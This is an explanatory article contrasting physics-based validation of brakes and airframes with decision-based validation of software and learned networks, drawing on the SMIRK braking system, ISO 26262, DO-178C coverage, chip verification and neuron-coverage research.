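# Physics-based and decision-based validation: why testing learned decision systems differs from testing deterministic engineering functions

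## What is the difference between physics-based and decision-based validation?

Physics-based validation and decision-based validation are two ways of showing that a machine is safe enough to use. Physics-based validation suits functions governed by physical law, such as how a car slows when the brakes are applied. Decision-based validation is for functions that use written logic or a trained model to make a choice, such as whether to brake. Engineers have practised both for decades, mostly in separate industries. Automated vehicles combine both kinds of function, and *Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review in *Electronics*, attributes to that combination much of the unsolved difficulty of showing that these vehicles are safe.

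A car's brakes and the function that decides when to brake for a pedestrian illustrate the difference. Modern brakes contain some software, such as anti-lock control, but stopping distance depends on speed, friction and road surface. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a fully documented pedestrian braking system, called SMIRK, which runs only in a driving simulator. Its radar tracks objects ahead. When an object would reach the car in less than four seconds if both kept their present motion, a program passes the latest camera image to a trained network, which classifies it as showing a pedestrian or not. If the network detects a pedestrian and further checks don't reject the image as too unlike the training data, the car brakes at full power.

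### The vocabulary of testing

Verification checks whether a product meets its written specification, while validation checks whether it does what its users and the public need in real use. A product can pass verification and fail validation. SMIRK's specification, for example, covers only upright pedestrians, so a version that met it fully would still not help someone who had fallen in the road.

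The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions for which engineers design a system. Borg and colleagues gave SMIRK a very small ODD: a single-lane country road with clear markings, daylight and clear weather, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

A scenario describes a course of events, with its actors and parameters, in which engineers test the system. Course material at roboticlab.eu distinguishes three levels of detail: a plain description, such as a pedestrian crossing from the left; a family of cases in which speeds and distances are left open; and a single run with every value filled in.

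Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions, scenarios or code elements that the tests have exercised, so it depends heavily on the set chosen. For SMIRK's system tests with pedestrians, the team split six parameters (starting side, distance, appearance, walking speed, crossing angle and car speed) into ranges. They ran 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations, about 1%, but report that these runs cover all pairs of values. This cannot be literally true, because six appearances and five angles already make 30 pairs and each run tests only one of them. Only one pedestrian in the published list comes straight towards the car.

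### Three steps and an argument

Any test, whether of a brake or a braking decision, has three steps, which the review and roboticlab.eu's *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy* describe in nearly the same words. Engineers generate a case from the ODD, execute it on the real product or in a simulation, and judge the result against a correctness criterion, the rule that separates right from wrong. For the brake, they pick a speed and a surface, stop the car, and compare the measured distance with a limit. For SMIRK, they pick a scenario, run the simulator, and check that the car braked for the pedestrian or did not brake for a traffic cone.

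Writing test cases by hand soon becomes too slow, so testers use programs that generate them at random within set bounds. Physical execution is accurate by definition but slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Simulation is quick and harmless, but only as good as its model of the world. To judge the results, engineers use either a golden model, which is an independently verified reference whose output they can compare with the product's, or an anti-model, which is a list of states the product must never enter, such as a collision.

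The verdict on one of SMIRK's 25 runs depends on that choice. The pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second. The gap was closing at about 19 metres per second, which left roughly one second to act. SMIRK commanded full braking at the first frame it could, but the car had barely slowed when it hit the pedestrian. There was too little room to brake, so the run failed under the anti-model even though the decision function did exactly what the specification required.

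Engineers can't run every case, so in addition to the three steps they build an argument for completeness. They keep a growing record of which parts of the ODD they have explored and what happened, and use it to argue, in terms of probability, that they have tested enough for the harm the product could do. When a product fails in the field, they ask why their tests missed the problem and extend the tests. The argument for completeness depends on how much one result reveals about neighbouring cases that nobody ran, which differs sharply between brakes and braking decisions.

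### Where the distinction comes from

The computer scientist David Parnas contrasted continuous physical systems with software in the 1980s, but the terms "physics-based" and "decision-based" are more recent. In a lecture, *Scalable Methods for Verifying Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Rahul Razdan (2024), an engineer with a background in chip design, listed continuous and monotone behaviour as the "good properties" of physical systems and noted that digital decision systems need not have either. *Intersection of Autonomy with Governance*, a roboticlab.eu course text that he signed in June 2025, uses both terms, and the review of November 2025 shares whole passages with it. These documents are versions of one proposal, so their agreement with each other is not independent support.

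In physics-based execution, a small change in conditions typically produces a small change in outcome. That is continuity. Often the outcome also moves in one direction only as an input grows, which is monotonicity. Stopping distance grows with speed, so for any given gap there is a critical speed above which the car hits the obstacle, and an engineer who has found that speed need not test the slower ones. Physical law also rules out a great many scenarios from the start, because no real pedestrian floats or vanishes. (SMIRK contains a hand-written check that rejects pedestrians who appear to be flying.)

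In decision-based execution, no law forces the output for one input to resemble the output for a nearby input. SMIRK passes an image to its network at a predicted 3.9 seconds to collision but not at 4.1. The network gives each figure it finds a confidence score, and the team set the cut-off at 0.448, so a figure that scores 0.45 counts as a pedestrian and one that scores 0.44 does not. Testers therefore have to explore the whole ODD, according to roboticlab.eu, and they rely on random generation to find failures that nobody thought to look for.

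The distinction between physics-based and decision-based validation is less sharp than the names suggest. The review claims monotonicity only "in many interesting dimensions" of physical systems, and Razdan acknowledges in the slides that a physical system can be so densely connected that a tiny disturbance has a large effect, known as the butterfly effect. Engineers have to check each physical function for regularity. Digital systems also have some advantages, since testers can set their inputs exactly, observe their internal states, and sometimes divide a system into parts that they can test separately.

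The review also defines the decision-based class very broadly, to include all information technology, whether or not it uses AI. The class covers payroll programs as well as neural networks, and it also covers SMIRK's four-second rule, which a person wrote and anybody can read. This breadth causes some problems, because learned functions bring difficulties that ordinary software does not have, and a two-way split hides them.

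To show how the two kinds of execution meet in an autonomous system, the review describes four nested layers, numbered from the outside in. Layer 4, at the core, is the physical world, which for SMIRK means the car, the road and the pedestrian. Layer 3 holds the actuators and sensors, here the brakes, radar and camera, which still behave in a largely physical way. Layer 2 is computation and AI, which includes the time-to-collision program and the trained network. Layer 1 is the testing itself. Testers want to know whether the car will physically hit the pedestrian, but they can find out only through layer 2, where behavior is no longer regular. One remedy the review proposes is a runtime guardian, a simpler and more formally specified function that limits what layer 2 may do.

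### How a learned function is made

SMIRK's network learned to recognise pedestrians from labelled images, without a hand-written rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Borg and colleagues scripted 4,928 simulated scenarios with eight different figures, and the simulator marked the figure's position in every image. They trained the network on three of the figures and kept the other five for testing. The network has about 7.5 million adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each batch of eight training images, a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the marked answers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. The team stopped after ten passes through the training images and saved the parameters in a file of about 14 megabytes. This file is the learned function, and an engineer who read every number in it would not find a rule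 for recognising pedestrians. More recent driving models have billions of parameters, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports that their internals also do not map onto the terms used in driving specifications, such as lanes, vehicles and right of way.

### Why determinism is not the dividing line

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a paper on aircraft systems, explains that a trained model that does not keep learning in use is a fixed function, which returns the same output whenever it receives the same input. If a network like SMIRK's misses the pedestrian in a given image, it will miss the pedestrian in that image every time. The common distinction that conventional software is deterministic and machine learning is not, which appears in a table in roboticlab.eu's *Validation Approaches* and in Razdan's slides, is therefore misleading for such a network.

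Non-determinism does arise earlier, during training. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) gives the example of PyTorch, the software library Borg and colleagues used to train SMIRK's detector. PyTorch selects the fastest way to execute the code as it runs, which can affect what the network learns, so repeating the same training procedure can produce a different function. This source of variation no longer applies once the parameters are fixed.

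If anything, the brake is the less deterministic of the two examples. Two stops from the same speed never give exactly the same measurements. Engineers can tolerate this variation because it is small and predictable.

The fixed network's responses are hard to predict. Its designers want it to respond correctly to every input in the ODD, but they know the correct responses only for the examples they have labelled. For other inputs, they have to run the network to find out what it does. SMIRK's training images, for example, contained no children. Engineers who had not helped develop the network tested the recognition component on images of a child, and it found the child in 99.4% of the images where the child was within 80 metres. That is a good result for a figure absent from training, but nobody could have predicted it from the network's parameters.

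Pai's definition of failure probability shows where chance enters:

P(failure) = Σ w(x) · p(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. The term w(x) is 1 if the function gives the wrong response to x and 0 if it gives the right one, and p(x) is the probability that x occurs. Since w is fixed once training ends, the only randomness is in which inputs occur on the road.

A failure rate for a learned function therefore means little without a description of the test conditions. In the independent tests, SMIRK's detector, before any further checks, found 84% of figures cut off by the edge of the image, against 99.8% of all figures within 50 metres. A hypothetical detector that misses 16% of cut-off figures and 0.1% of whole ones would miss about 0.26% of all figures if 1% of them were cut off, and about 1.7% if 10% were. Its failure rate would rise more than sixfold without any change to its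 parameters.

### Regularity, specification and the origin of failures

Setting determinism aside leaves three real differences. The review bases its distinction on one of them, regularity, which is whether results at tested points constrain the results between them.

Another difference is in specification. A brake's central requirement is a number, the distance within which the car must stop. SMIRK's top-level requirement is that it shall brake "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent." The team could turn "imminent" into a number, four seconds, but they could not do the same for "pedestrian", because nobody has a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The labelled images stand in for one. The review calls such functions specification-less and includes perception, localization and path planning among them, which make up most of what a self-driving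 car computes. The review's wide decision-based class is not uniform in this respect. It also includes hand-written software, much of which is closer to the brake because its programmers usually have a specification to check it against.

The last difference is where failures come from. Brakes fail through physical processes, called failure mechanisms, such as pad wear and fluid leaks. These cause random failures, which occur at a rate that engineers can measure, though a brake can also fail because it was badly designed. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic, meaning that they come from the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. Civil aviation has long treated the two kinds of failure separately. As Pai describes the practice, a failure with minor effects may occur at most once in a thousand flight hours on average, but engineers verify such numerical limits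 only for hardware. For software, the guidelines call for a development process whose rigour increases with the severity of the possible harm. Pai expects regulators to demand numerical targets for learned components as well. Such targets can apply to systematic errors because these still occur with some frequency when the inputs vary.

Borg and colleagues describe two safety standards for cars. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from a function that works as intended but is not good enough for the situation. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian while all its components are working, the hazard falls under ISO 21448. An engineer who validates a brake can list the known ways brakes fail and address each with a test and a safety argument. For decision-based functions, the review calls that approach "antithetical" to the purpose, because the failures that matter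 most are the ones nobody has listed.

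## How is a physical function such as a brake shown to be safe?

Engineers show that a brake is safe with a formula for stopping distance, a few measured stops under demanding conditions, and an analysis of how its parts can fail. The formula comes from elementary mechanics. A car of mass m travelling at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². To slow it at a steady rate a, the brakes must apply a force m·a, which uses up that energy over a distance of v²/(2a). The car also travels some way at full speed between the moment the driver touches the pedal and the moment the brakes take hold. If that delay is t, the stopping distance is

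d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, a delay of 0.3 seconds adds about 8 metres to the stopping distance. Braking at 8 m/s² takes about another 48 metres, so the car stops in just under 57 metres.

UN Regulation 13-H, which applies to passenger cars in Europe and many other countries, sets a stopping-distance limit of the same form as the formula above. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, a car braking from v km/h with its engine disconnected must stop within 0.1v + 0.0060v² metres, which is 70 metres at 100 km/h. It must also decelerate at 6.43 m/s² or more. The first term allows for 0.36 seconds at full speed, and the second is the braking distance at a steady 6.43 m/s². The example car stops about 13 metres inside the limit. The distance is measured from when the driver begins to press the pedal, so it excludes the driver's reaction time,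 and one second of that at 100 km/h would add 28 metres.

ISO's *Passenger cars* (2022) standardises a reference method for measuring stopping distance with anti-lock brakes, designed to give nearly the same result each time.

### One test at the worst corner

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the example car always stops within 100 metres. The speed may be anything up to 100 km/h, the load anything up to the permitted maximum, and the road may slope downhill by up to 5%. The friction coefficient (the ratio of the tyres' grip to the weight pressing them down) may be as low as 0.5, roughly that of a wet road. Ten values for each of these four parameters would make 10,000 combinations.

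Physics makes nearly all of those tests unnecessary. More speed increases both terms of the formula. A heavier car needs more force for the same deceleration, gravity works against the brakes on a downhill slope, and lower friction limits the force that the tyres can pass to the road. None of these changes shortens the stop, so the longest stop must occur when all four parameters are at their worst. In that case the tyres' grip is the limit, the deceleration is about 9.81 × (0.5 − 0.05), or 4.4 m/s², and the formula gives a stop of about 96 metres. If the real car also stops within 100 metres under those conditions, it will do so in the other 9,999 cases. The team will repeat this test a few times because measurements vary.

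The argument holds only for monotone parameters, and pedal force is not monotone. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), a study for the US road safety agency, describes how a tyre's grip rises to a peak as it slips more against the road, then falls. A driver without anti-lock brakes can therefore lengthen the stop by pressing too hard.

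A full car may take longer to stop, but an empty one has less weight on its rear wheels, which makes them easier to lock. Locked rear wheels lose much of their ability to keep the car pointing along its path. Regulation 13-H applies its basic stopping test to the car both laden and unladen, and it requires that in cars without anti-lock brakes the rear wheels do not lock before the front ones.

The regulation specifies a level road with good grip and no disturbing wind, rather than the worst case for every parameter. This makes the results easy to compare, and engineers work out the effect of slopes and wet surfaces separately. The regulation does test extremes of heat and component failure, whose effects are harder to calculate. In the heat test, the driver brakes fifteen times at 45-second intervals, each time from as much as 120 km/h down to half that speed. The hot brakes must then still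 achieve 75% of the required performance, which corresponds to stopping within 90 metres from 100 km/h. In another test, engineers simulate a failure in the main braking system, and the parts that still work must slow the car at 2.44 m/s² or more.

### How parts wear out and break

Engineers study failure mechanisms to find out how a car will brake after ten years, because a good stop when the car is new does not show this. Many of these mechanisms follow curves that engineers can measure in a laboratory.

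Fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loads, each too small to break the part on its own. Engineers load a series of samples at different stress levels, count the cycles until each one breaks, and plot stress against lifetime. August Wöhler, a German railway engineer, pioneered this kind of testing on axles in the nineteenth century. For many metals, lifetime falls roughly as a power of the stress. If the power is five, 10% more stress shortens the life of the part by 38%. Brake pads wear in a simpler way, losing material roughly in proportion to the force on the pad and the distance the disc slides past it, so engineers can use measured wear to set a sensible inspection interval.

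Engineers also use failure mode and effects analysis to find out systematically which failures matter. They list each function of a system, the ways it can fail, the effects of each failure and its possible causes. For example, a brake line might lose pressure (the failure) because a hose leaks (the cause), so the vehicle takes longer to stop (the effect). In a full analysis, engineers also estimate how likely each cause is and how likely existing checks are to detect it. Becker and colleagues left out those estimates because they were analysing a generic brake rather than a specific design. They note that most light vehicles have at least two separate hydraulic circuits, so a leak in one leaves the other working.

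A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose each of two brake circuits has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on a given trip. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10 billion. But if there is also a 1 in 10 million chance that overheated brake fluid disables both at once, this shared cause is a thousand times as likely as two separate failures, and a third circuit using the same fluid would hardly help.

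The probabilities at the bottom of the tree come from service records and life tests. Two failures in 10 million hours of operation, for example, suggest a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Good components rarely fail during a test of reasonable length, so engineers speed up the ageing with heat, vibration or heavier loads. For electronics that age through heat, such as those in an anti-lock control unit, they often use the Arrhenius equation, which comes from chemistry:

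acceleration factor = exp[(E/k) · (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Here E is the activation energy, which describes how strongly the ageing process depends on temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and both temperatures are in kelvin. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a normal operating temperature of 55 °C and a test oven at 125 °C, the acceleration factor is about 78. This means 1,000 hours in the oven represent about 78,000 hours of use, or almost nine years of continuous operation.

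That result depends on the assumed activation energy. If the true value is 0.5 electronvolts, the factor falls to about 22 and the same test covers only two and a half years. The oven may also cause a failure that would never happen on the road, such as a plastic connector that softens at 125 °C. Engineers therefore take failed parts apart to check that they failed through the mechanism the equation describes.

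### From a hazard to a failure target

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for hazards caused by malfunctions, sets out a process for this work. *Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* outlines the process for a brake in eight steps, from hazard analysis through design and testing to an independent audit. Becker and colleagues carried out the early steps in detail for a hydraulic brake with anti-lock, traction and stability control.

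They asked what would happen if each function of the brake were absent, too strong, too weak, badly timed, in the wrong direction, unrequested or stuck. They also used a second method to look for unsafe commands from the driver or the control unit. Combining the results gave nine vehicle-level hazards, including unintended deceleration.

ISO 26262 grades each hazard on three scales. Severity, from 1 to 3, is how badly people could be hurt. Exposure, from 1 to 4, is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability, from 1 to 3, is how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm. A complete loss of braking at motorway speed would plausibly get the highest grade on all three, because the crash could kill, motorway driving is common and few drivers could recover.

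The standard's table then works like a sum. A total of 10 gives Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D, the strictest. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. The hazards that Becker and colleagues found ranged from ordinary quality management to level D. To deal with them, the team wrote eight safety goals and 198 more detailed requirements.

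The integrity level determines how rigorous the later work must be, and at the higher levels it also sets a numerical target for random failures of electrical and electronic hardware. At level D, failures that could violate a safety goal must occur less than once in 100 million hours. A fleet of a million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would have fewer than four such failures a year. Engineers cannot test a single brake controller for 100 million hours, so they calculate its failure rate from those of its components, often with a fault tree. The standard addresses design errors through reviews, audits and tests with deliberately introduced faults.

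Becker and colleagues included braking requests from other vehicle systems in their analysis but assumed that those systems were working correctly. If a network like SMIRK's mistook a shadow for a pedestrian and requested full braking, the brake could meet all 198 requirements while stopping the car unnecessarily.

### Breaking a wing on purpose

Aircraft designers use a safety factor to allow for variation in materials, errors in the calculations and loads greater than expected. They calculate the limit load, the greatest load they expect the structure to meet in service, and design it to withstand 1.5 times as much, known as the ultimate load. *Static testing of a A400M complete structure* describes how a military transport aircraft is tested. Engineers load the airframe to its limit load and then to its ultimate load. They then increase the load until something breaks, to find out how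 much strength is left for later, heavier versions.

AviationPros' *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* (2006) reported that an Airbus A380 wing ruptured during a ground test in Toulouse in February 2006. According to AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?*, the wing failed at 145% of its limit load, 3.3% short of the target. AINonline's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) adds that the wingtips were more than 24 feet (7.3 metres) above their normal position when the wing failed, and that the structure cracked between the engines. The article suggests that earlier efforts to save weight may have left no margin for error in the test.

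The wing missed its target, but the test still provided strong evidence of safety. The structure had carried 45% more than the greatest load expected in service. The result also applied to many untested loads, since a wing that can withstand a pattern of bending can normally withstand the same pattern at lower force. Airbus's computer model had predicted the breaking point to within about 3%, according to AINonline, so engineers had good reason to trust it when working out what to strengthen. Airbus said the wing might need refinements at certain points, and the European and American authorities certified the aircraft that December.

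### Checking a simulation against measurements

Manufacturers cannot afford to break a wing for every mix of gust, manoeuvre and fuel load, so they simulate most combinations and need to justify trusting the results. *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a non-binding draft from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), explains how they can do this.

Engineers first check that the program solves its equations correctly. A structural simulation of a wing, for example, divides it into small elements, and the numerical error should shrink as those elements get smaller. Engineers then compare the simulation's predictions with physical tests. They usually start with small samples of material and move on to structural details and larger components, sometimes finishing with the complete aircraft. Testing in stages makes it easier to find where a prediction goes wrong.

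Analysts should make their predictions before they see the measurements, so that they can't adjust the model to fit them. A predicted deformation should normally fall within 5% of the measured one, and a predicted stress or strain within 10%. For a wingtip that rises 7.3 metres, 5% is about 37 centimetres. EASA treats these figures as common practice and allows exceptions, for example in non-critical conditions.

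When the model's predictions don't match the test results, analysts may calibrate it by adjusting its physical parameters. EASA warns against doing this blindly, because a model tuned to fit one test may be wrong in other conditions. It recommends collecting more data, which may show that the analysts had misunderstood the material or how the parts were joined.

Engineers check the loads on a wing separately from the model of the wing, because even an accurate model is of little use if the loads are wrong. EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads* includes guidance on using flight measurements to validate the methods that predict flight loads. EASA's *Reliability of Composite Analysis* notes that certification of airframes made from composites, which are newer materials, still relies heavily on physical testing, despite its cost and the great improvement in simulation.

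These checks support predictions beyond the tested cases because the same equations still apply. For example, the equations for how metal bends are the same in a test at 100% of limit load and a simulated gust at 80%. If a simulation matches the measurements at several well-chosen points, engineers have a physical reason to trust its predictions between those points. They have less reason to trust it where a different mechanism might apply.

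### When physics is irregular

In some physical systems, a small change in conditions can have a large effect. A thin strut under increasing compression shortens very slightly until, at a critical load, it buckles, suddenly bowing sideways and collapsing. The worst-corner argument usually still holds, because adding more load does not make the strut safe again, so a test at the highest load will still find the problem. Leonhard Euler's eighteenth-century formula also predicts the critical load of an ideal strut from its length, shape and stiffness.

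Resonance is harder to test for because the worst case can lie in the middle of the operating range. Suppose an engine running at 3,000 revolutions per minute shakes a lightly damped bracket at the bracket's natural frequency. If the damping is 2% of the level that would prevent oscillation, the bracket moves 25 times as far as it would under the same force applied steadily. At the engine's top speed of 6,000 revolutions per minute, the same shaking force moves it only a third as far as the steady force would. An engineer who tested only at top speed would see one seventy-fifth of the worst vibration. Engineers therefore sweep through the whole speed range. They also shake complete aircraft on the ground and compare the measured natural frequencies with those the model predicts. EASA considers a difference of 10% potentially acceptable.

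Flutter is a vibration of a wing or tail that draws energy from the airflow. Above a critical speed, the vibration can gain energy faster than the structure can absorb it, and the part may break within seconds. Small defects can lower that speed. In a conference talk, EASA (2026) listed mandatory safety orders related to flutter. They involved a missing pin in an aileron, worn and loose parts, damaged dampers, and drain holes to keep water from accumulating. An aircraft that was free of flutter when certified can therefore become vulnerable to it through poor maintenance.

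The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, is the most troubling case for the worst-corner argument. It entered passenger service in 1952, and in early 1954 two Comets broke up in flight, killing 56 people. One had made only about 1,300 flights and the other about 900. Before the accidents, de Havilland had tested a section of the cabin, which survived more than 15,000 pressurisation cycles.

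Investigators at Farnborough in England put a complete Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurised its cabin. The cabin burst after the equivalent of just over 3,000 flights, including those the aircraft had already made. A fatigue crack had started near the corner of an opening, where stress was much higher than in the rest of the skin.

In De Havilland's own test, the section probably lasted so long because the company had first overloaded it to about twice its working pressure. The overload stretched the metal around the corners of the windows. When the pressure was released, the surrounding skin squeezed that metal and left it in compression, which slowed the growth of cracks and made the section more durable than the aircraft that carried passengers.

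Engineers now know to look for this effect, and manufacturers generally use separate airframes for strength and fatigue tests. Engineers learned much of what they know about fatigue, flutter and resonance from structures that failed, so physical validation is reliable today in large part because of past accidents. But the knowledge carried over from one design to the next. Later pressurised aircraft had different shapes and windows, and engineers could still calculate where their skins were most likely to crack, because repeated stress damages the metal in the same way.

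## What changed when functions moved into software, and again when they were learned?

Engineers could apply what they learned about fatigue from the Comet to later aircraft, but programs share no material that fails in a common way. Parnas (1985) gave a classic account of why this matters in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, eight short essays explaining why he thought nobody could make the software for a planned US missile defence trustworthy. He had just resigned from a panel advising the government on the system's computing.

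### Software without physics

Analog systems are continuous, and Parnas wrote that they "can contain no hidden surprises" as long as each component stays within its normal range. Early digital systems were not continuous, but they had so few states that engineers could test every one. Computer hardware has an enormous number of states, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits, and designers can test one copy exhaustively. Software also has an enormous number of states, but it has neither continuity nor this repetition. Parnas thought better technology would not remove this difference.

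A function that takes three 32-bit numbers as inputs has about 8 × 10²⁸ possible input combinations. A computer testing a billion of them every second would need about 2.5 trillion years to test them all. Testers can't pick out a worst-case combination either. If a program fails for only one value of a 32-bit input, a million random tests have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of finding the failure.

Parnas saw two partial remedies. Programmers could divide software into small, orderly modules that a person can analyse completely, and they could use logic in place of continuous mathematics. In 1985 he thought neither was enough, because people could not follow all the ways the modules might interact, and the logical description of a program was often harder to understand than the program. Some of his pessimism was specific to missile defence, which nobody could test realistically before a war. His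 argument explains why software is hard to trust, but it doesn't prove that software can't be trustworthy, since airliners with software flight controls have carried passengers since 1988.

Software failures are systematic, so a second copy of a program gives no protection against them. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, carried two identical navigation units running code from the older Ariane 4. Less than 40 seconds into the flight, a number related to horizontal speed grew too large for the 16 bits the code allowed it, and the backup unit shut down. The main unit did the same a fraction of a second later, and the rocket swerved and broke up. Neither unit had a broken part, and the code had worked on Ariane 4 because that rocket's flight path kept the number small.

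### Requirements, reviews and coverage

Software has no physical failure mechanisms to list, so engineers try to prevent design mistakes and find the ones they make. For airborne software they usually follow DO-178C, guidelines from 2011 that American and European regulators accept. *Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that DO-178C shifted attention from physical failure mechanisms to functional defects. The guidelines sort software into five levels by the harm a failure could do. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, and 26 at level D, where the effects would be minor.

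Many of these objectives concern traceability. Developers break each system requirement into software requirements, then into details that a programmer can implement directly, and record which code implements which requirement. Reviewers check each step. The records help them find missing functions, where a requirement has no code, and code with no requirement, which may do something nobody asked for.

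Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests have exercised, which is called structural coverage. Consider a hypothetical rule: brake if a collision is less than four seconds away (A) and either the camera (B) or the radar (C) detects a pedestrian. Level C software needs statement coverage, which means that every statement has run at least once. One test in which the car brakes achieves that. Level B also needs decision coverage, so the whole rule must come out both true and false, which takes two tests. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough:

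| Test | A: under 4 seconds | B: camera | C: radar | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes within each pair. A rule with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but testers may need only 11 of them.

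If the programmer forgot the radar and wrote "A and B", tests 1 and 2 would pass, and test 4 would expose the mistake. But if the programmer wrote an "or" that is true only when exactly one sensor detects a pedestrian, all four tests would pass, and the car would not brake when both sensors detect a pedestrian. A careful tester working from the requirement should think of that case, but coverage would be 100% even without a test for it.

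Coverage also can't reveal a missing or wrong requirement. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. The software largely did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong to let a single sensor trigger the nose-down command.

These methods also don't produce a failure rate. The NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in the early 1990s that measuring a rate low enough for an airliner would take impossibly long.

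### Why chips are a counterexample

Computer chips are the best evidence that digital logic can be validated. Their outputs need not vary smoothly with their inputs, yet according to the review, engineers have successfully validated chips and systems with trillions of transistors.

Chip designers achieve this by accepting restrictions that make chips slower, less power-efficient and more expensive. At the lowest level, Maxwell's equations describe a chip's electric and magnetic fields, but they are far too slow to solve for a whole chip. Designers keep components electrically separate except where wires join them, so they can use the simpler mathematics of circuits. They then restrict the components to signals that travel one way and represent only 0 or 1, which lets them use logic. Finally, they add a clock and let the chip's memory elements change only when it ticks, so they can describe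 the chip as a machine that steps from one definite state to the next. At each level, software tools check that the design meets the restrictions that make the simpler description valid.

An adder shows what this structure makes possible. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs. The simplest design is a chain of 64 identical one-bit adders. Each takes one bit from each number and a carry from its neighbour, so it has eight possible combinations of inputs. An engineer can check all eight, then prove that adding another one-bit adder to a correct chain of any length keeps it correct. Faster adders are less regular, but a program can prove that they always give the same answers as the simple one.

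A whole processor is too complicated to prove correct in this way, so engineers also use constrained-random tests. A program generates huge numbers of random instruction sequences that obey the processor's rules. Engineers run them on a simulation of the design and compare the results with those of a golden model. They also record which combinations of events have occurred and steer the generator towards those that haven't.

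Faults still get through. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, noticed that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The chip worked out the digits of each result using a table of 1,066 entries, five of which were missing. Intel calculated that one random division in nine billion would go wrong, or one every 27,000 years for a typical spreadsheet user. IBM, which made a competing processor, assumed that users divided different numbers and did so more often. It estimated one error every 24 days, about 400,000 times as frequent as Intel's estimate. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million, and chipmakers began to rely much more on formal proof for arithmetic.

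Nobody disputed the right answer to the division. Chip engineers rely on a precise specification and a structure they designed to make checking possible, but a learned function often has neither.

### What a trained network takes away

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that the labelled examples that stand in for a written specification are always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible input. Developers can trace a requirement such as "detect pedestrians at dusk" to images taken at dusk, but not to the parameters that do the detecting. Linking every requirement to images therefore doesn't show that the network meets the requirements.

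Reviewers can still read the training program and inspect the labels, though not the parameters. The National Academies describe a network that learned to tell bears from dogs partly by using snow in the background. Its code and labels could have been correct. To find the problem, reviewers would have had to notice how many of the bears stood in snow, or test the network on images with altered backgrounds.

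Learned functions are also harder to correct. A programmer who fixes one line can often show that the change leaves most of the program unaffected. Engineers usually fix a network by training it further, which can alter every parameter, so they can't assume it will still pass the tests it passed before.

Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests execute, loses nearly all its value for learned networks. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that a single random input executed every line of code in most of the networks they tested. A typical image network performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions whatever the image shows, and its decisions depend on the numbers in those calculations. Some properties can still be formally proved, but the National Academies report that current methods do not scale to large networks, so engineers depend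 on testing.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), by Rick Salay and colleagues, examined how much of the car industry's standard still applies when functions are learned. Part 6 of the standard, which covers software, lists 75 techniques, 34 of them for software units. About 40% of the unit-level techniques do not apply to machine learning. Many of the standard's rules concern the form of hand-written code, such as giving each routine a single entry and exit.

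The percentage is a rough guide, because it counts every technique equally. A rule about entry points prevents mistakes that a network can't contain, so losing it matters little. Without structural coverage, though, testers have no measure of what they have missed. In a follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki adapted the requirements of Part 6 one by one for networks trained on labelled data and proposed new ones to fill the gaps. They wrote that the understanding of how to use machine learning safely was "still in its infancy."

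### The dispute over neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed a substitute for code coverage. A network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which combines its inputs into one number. The team chose a threshold t and counted a neuron as covered if its output exceeded t in at least one test:

neuron coverage = (neurons that exceed t in at least one test) / (all neurons)

With t set to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, ten random inputs executed all the code in each of 15 networks but covered less than 34% of the neurons in any of them, and less than 4% in three driving networks. The measure also varied with what an image showed. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, two images of the same digit activated an average of 74 neurons in common, compared with 46 for images of different digits.

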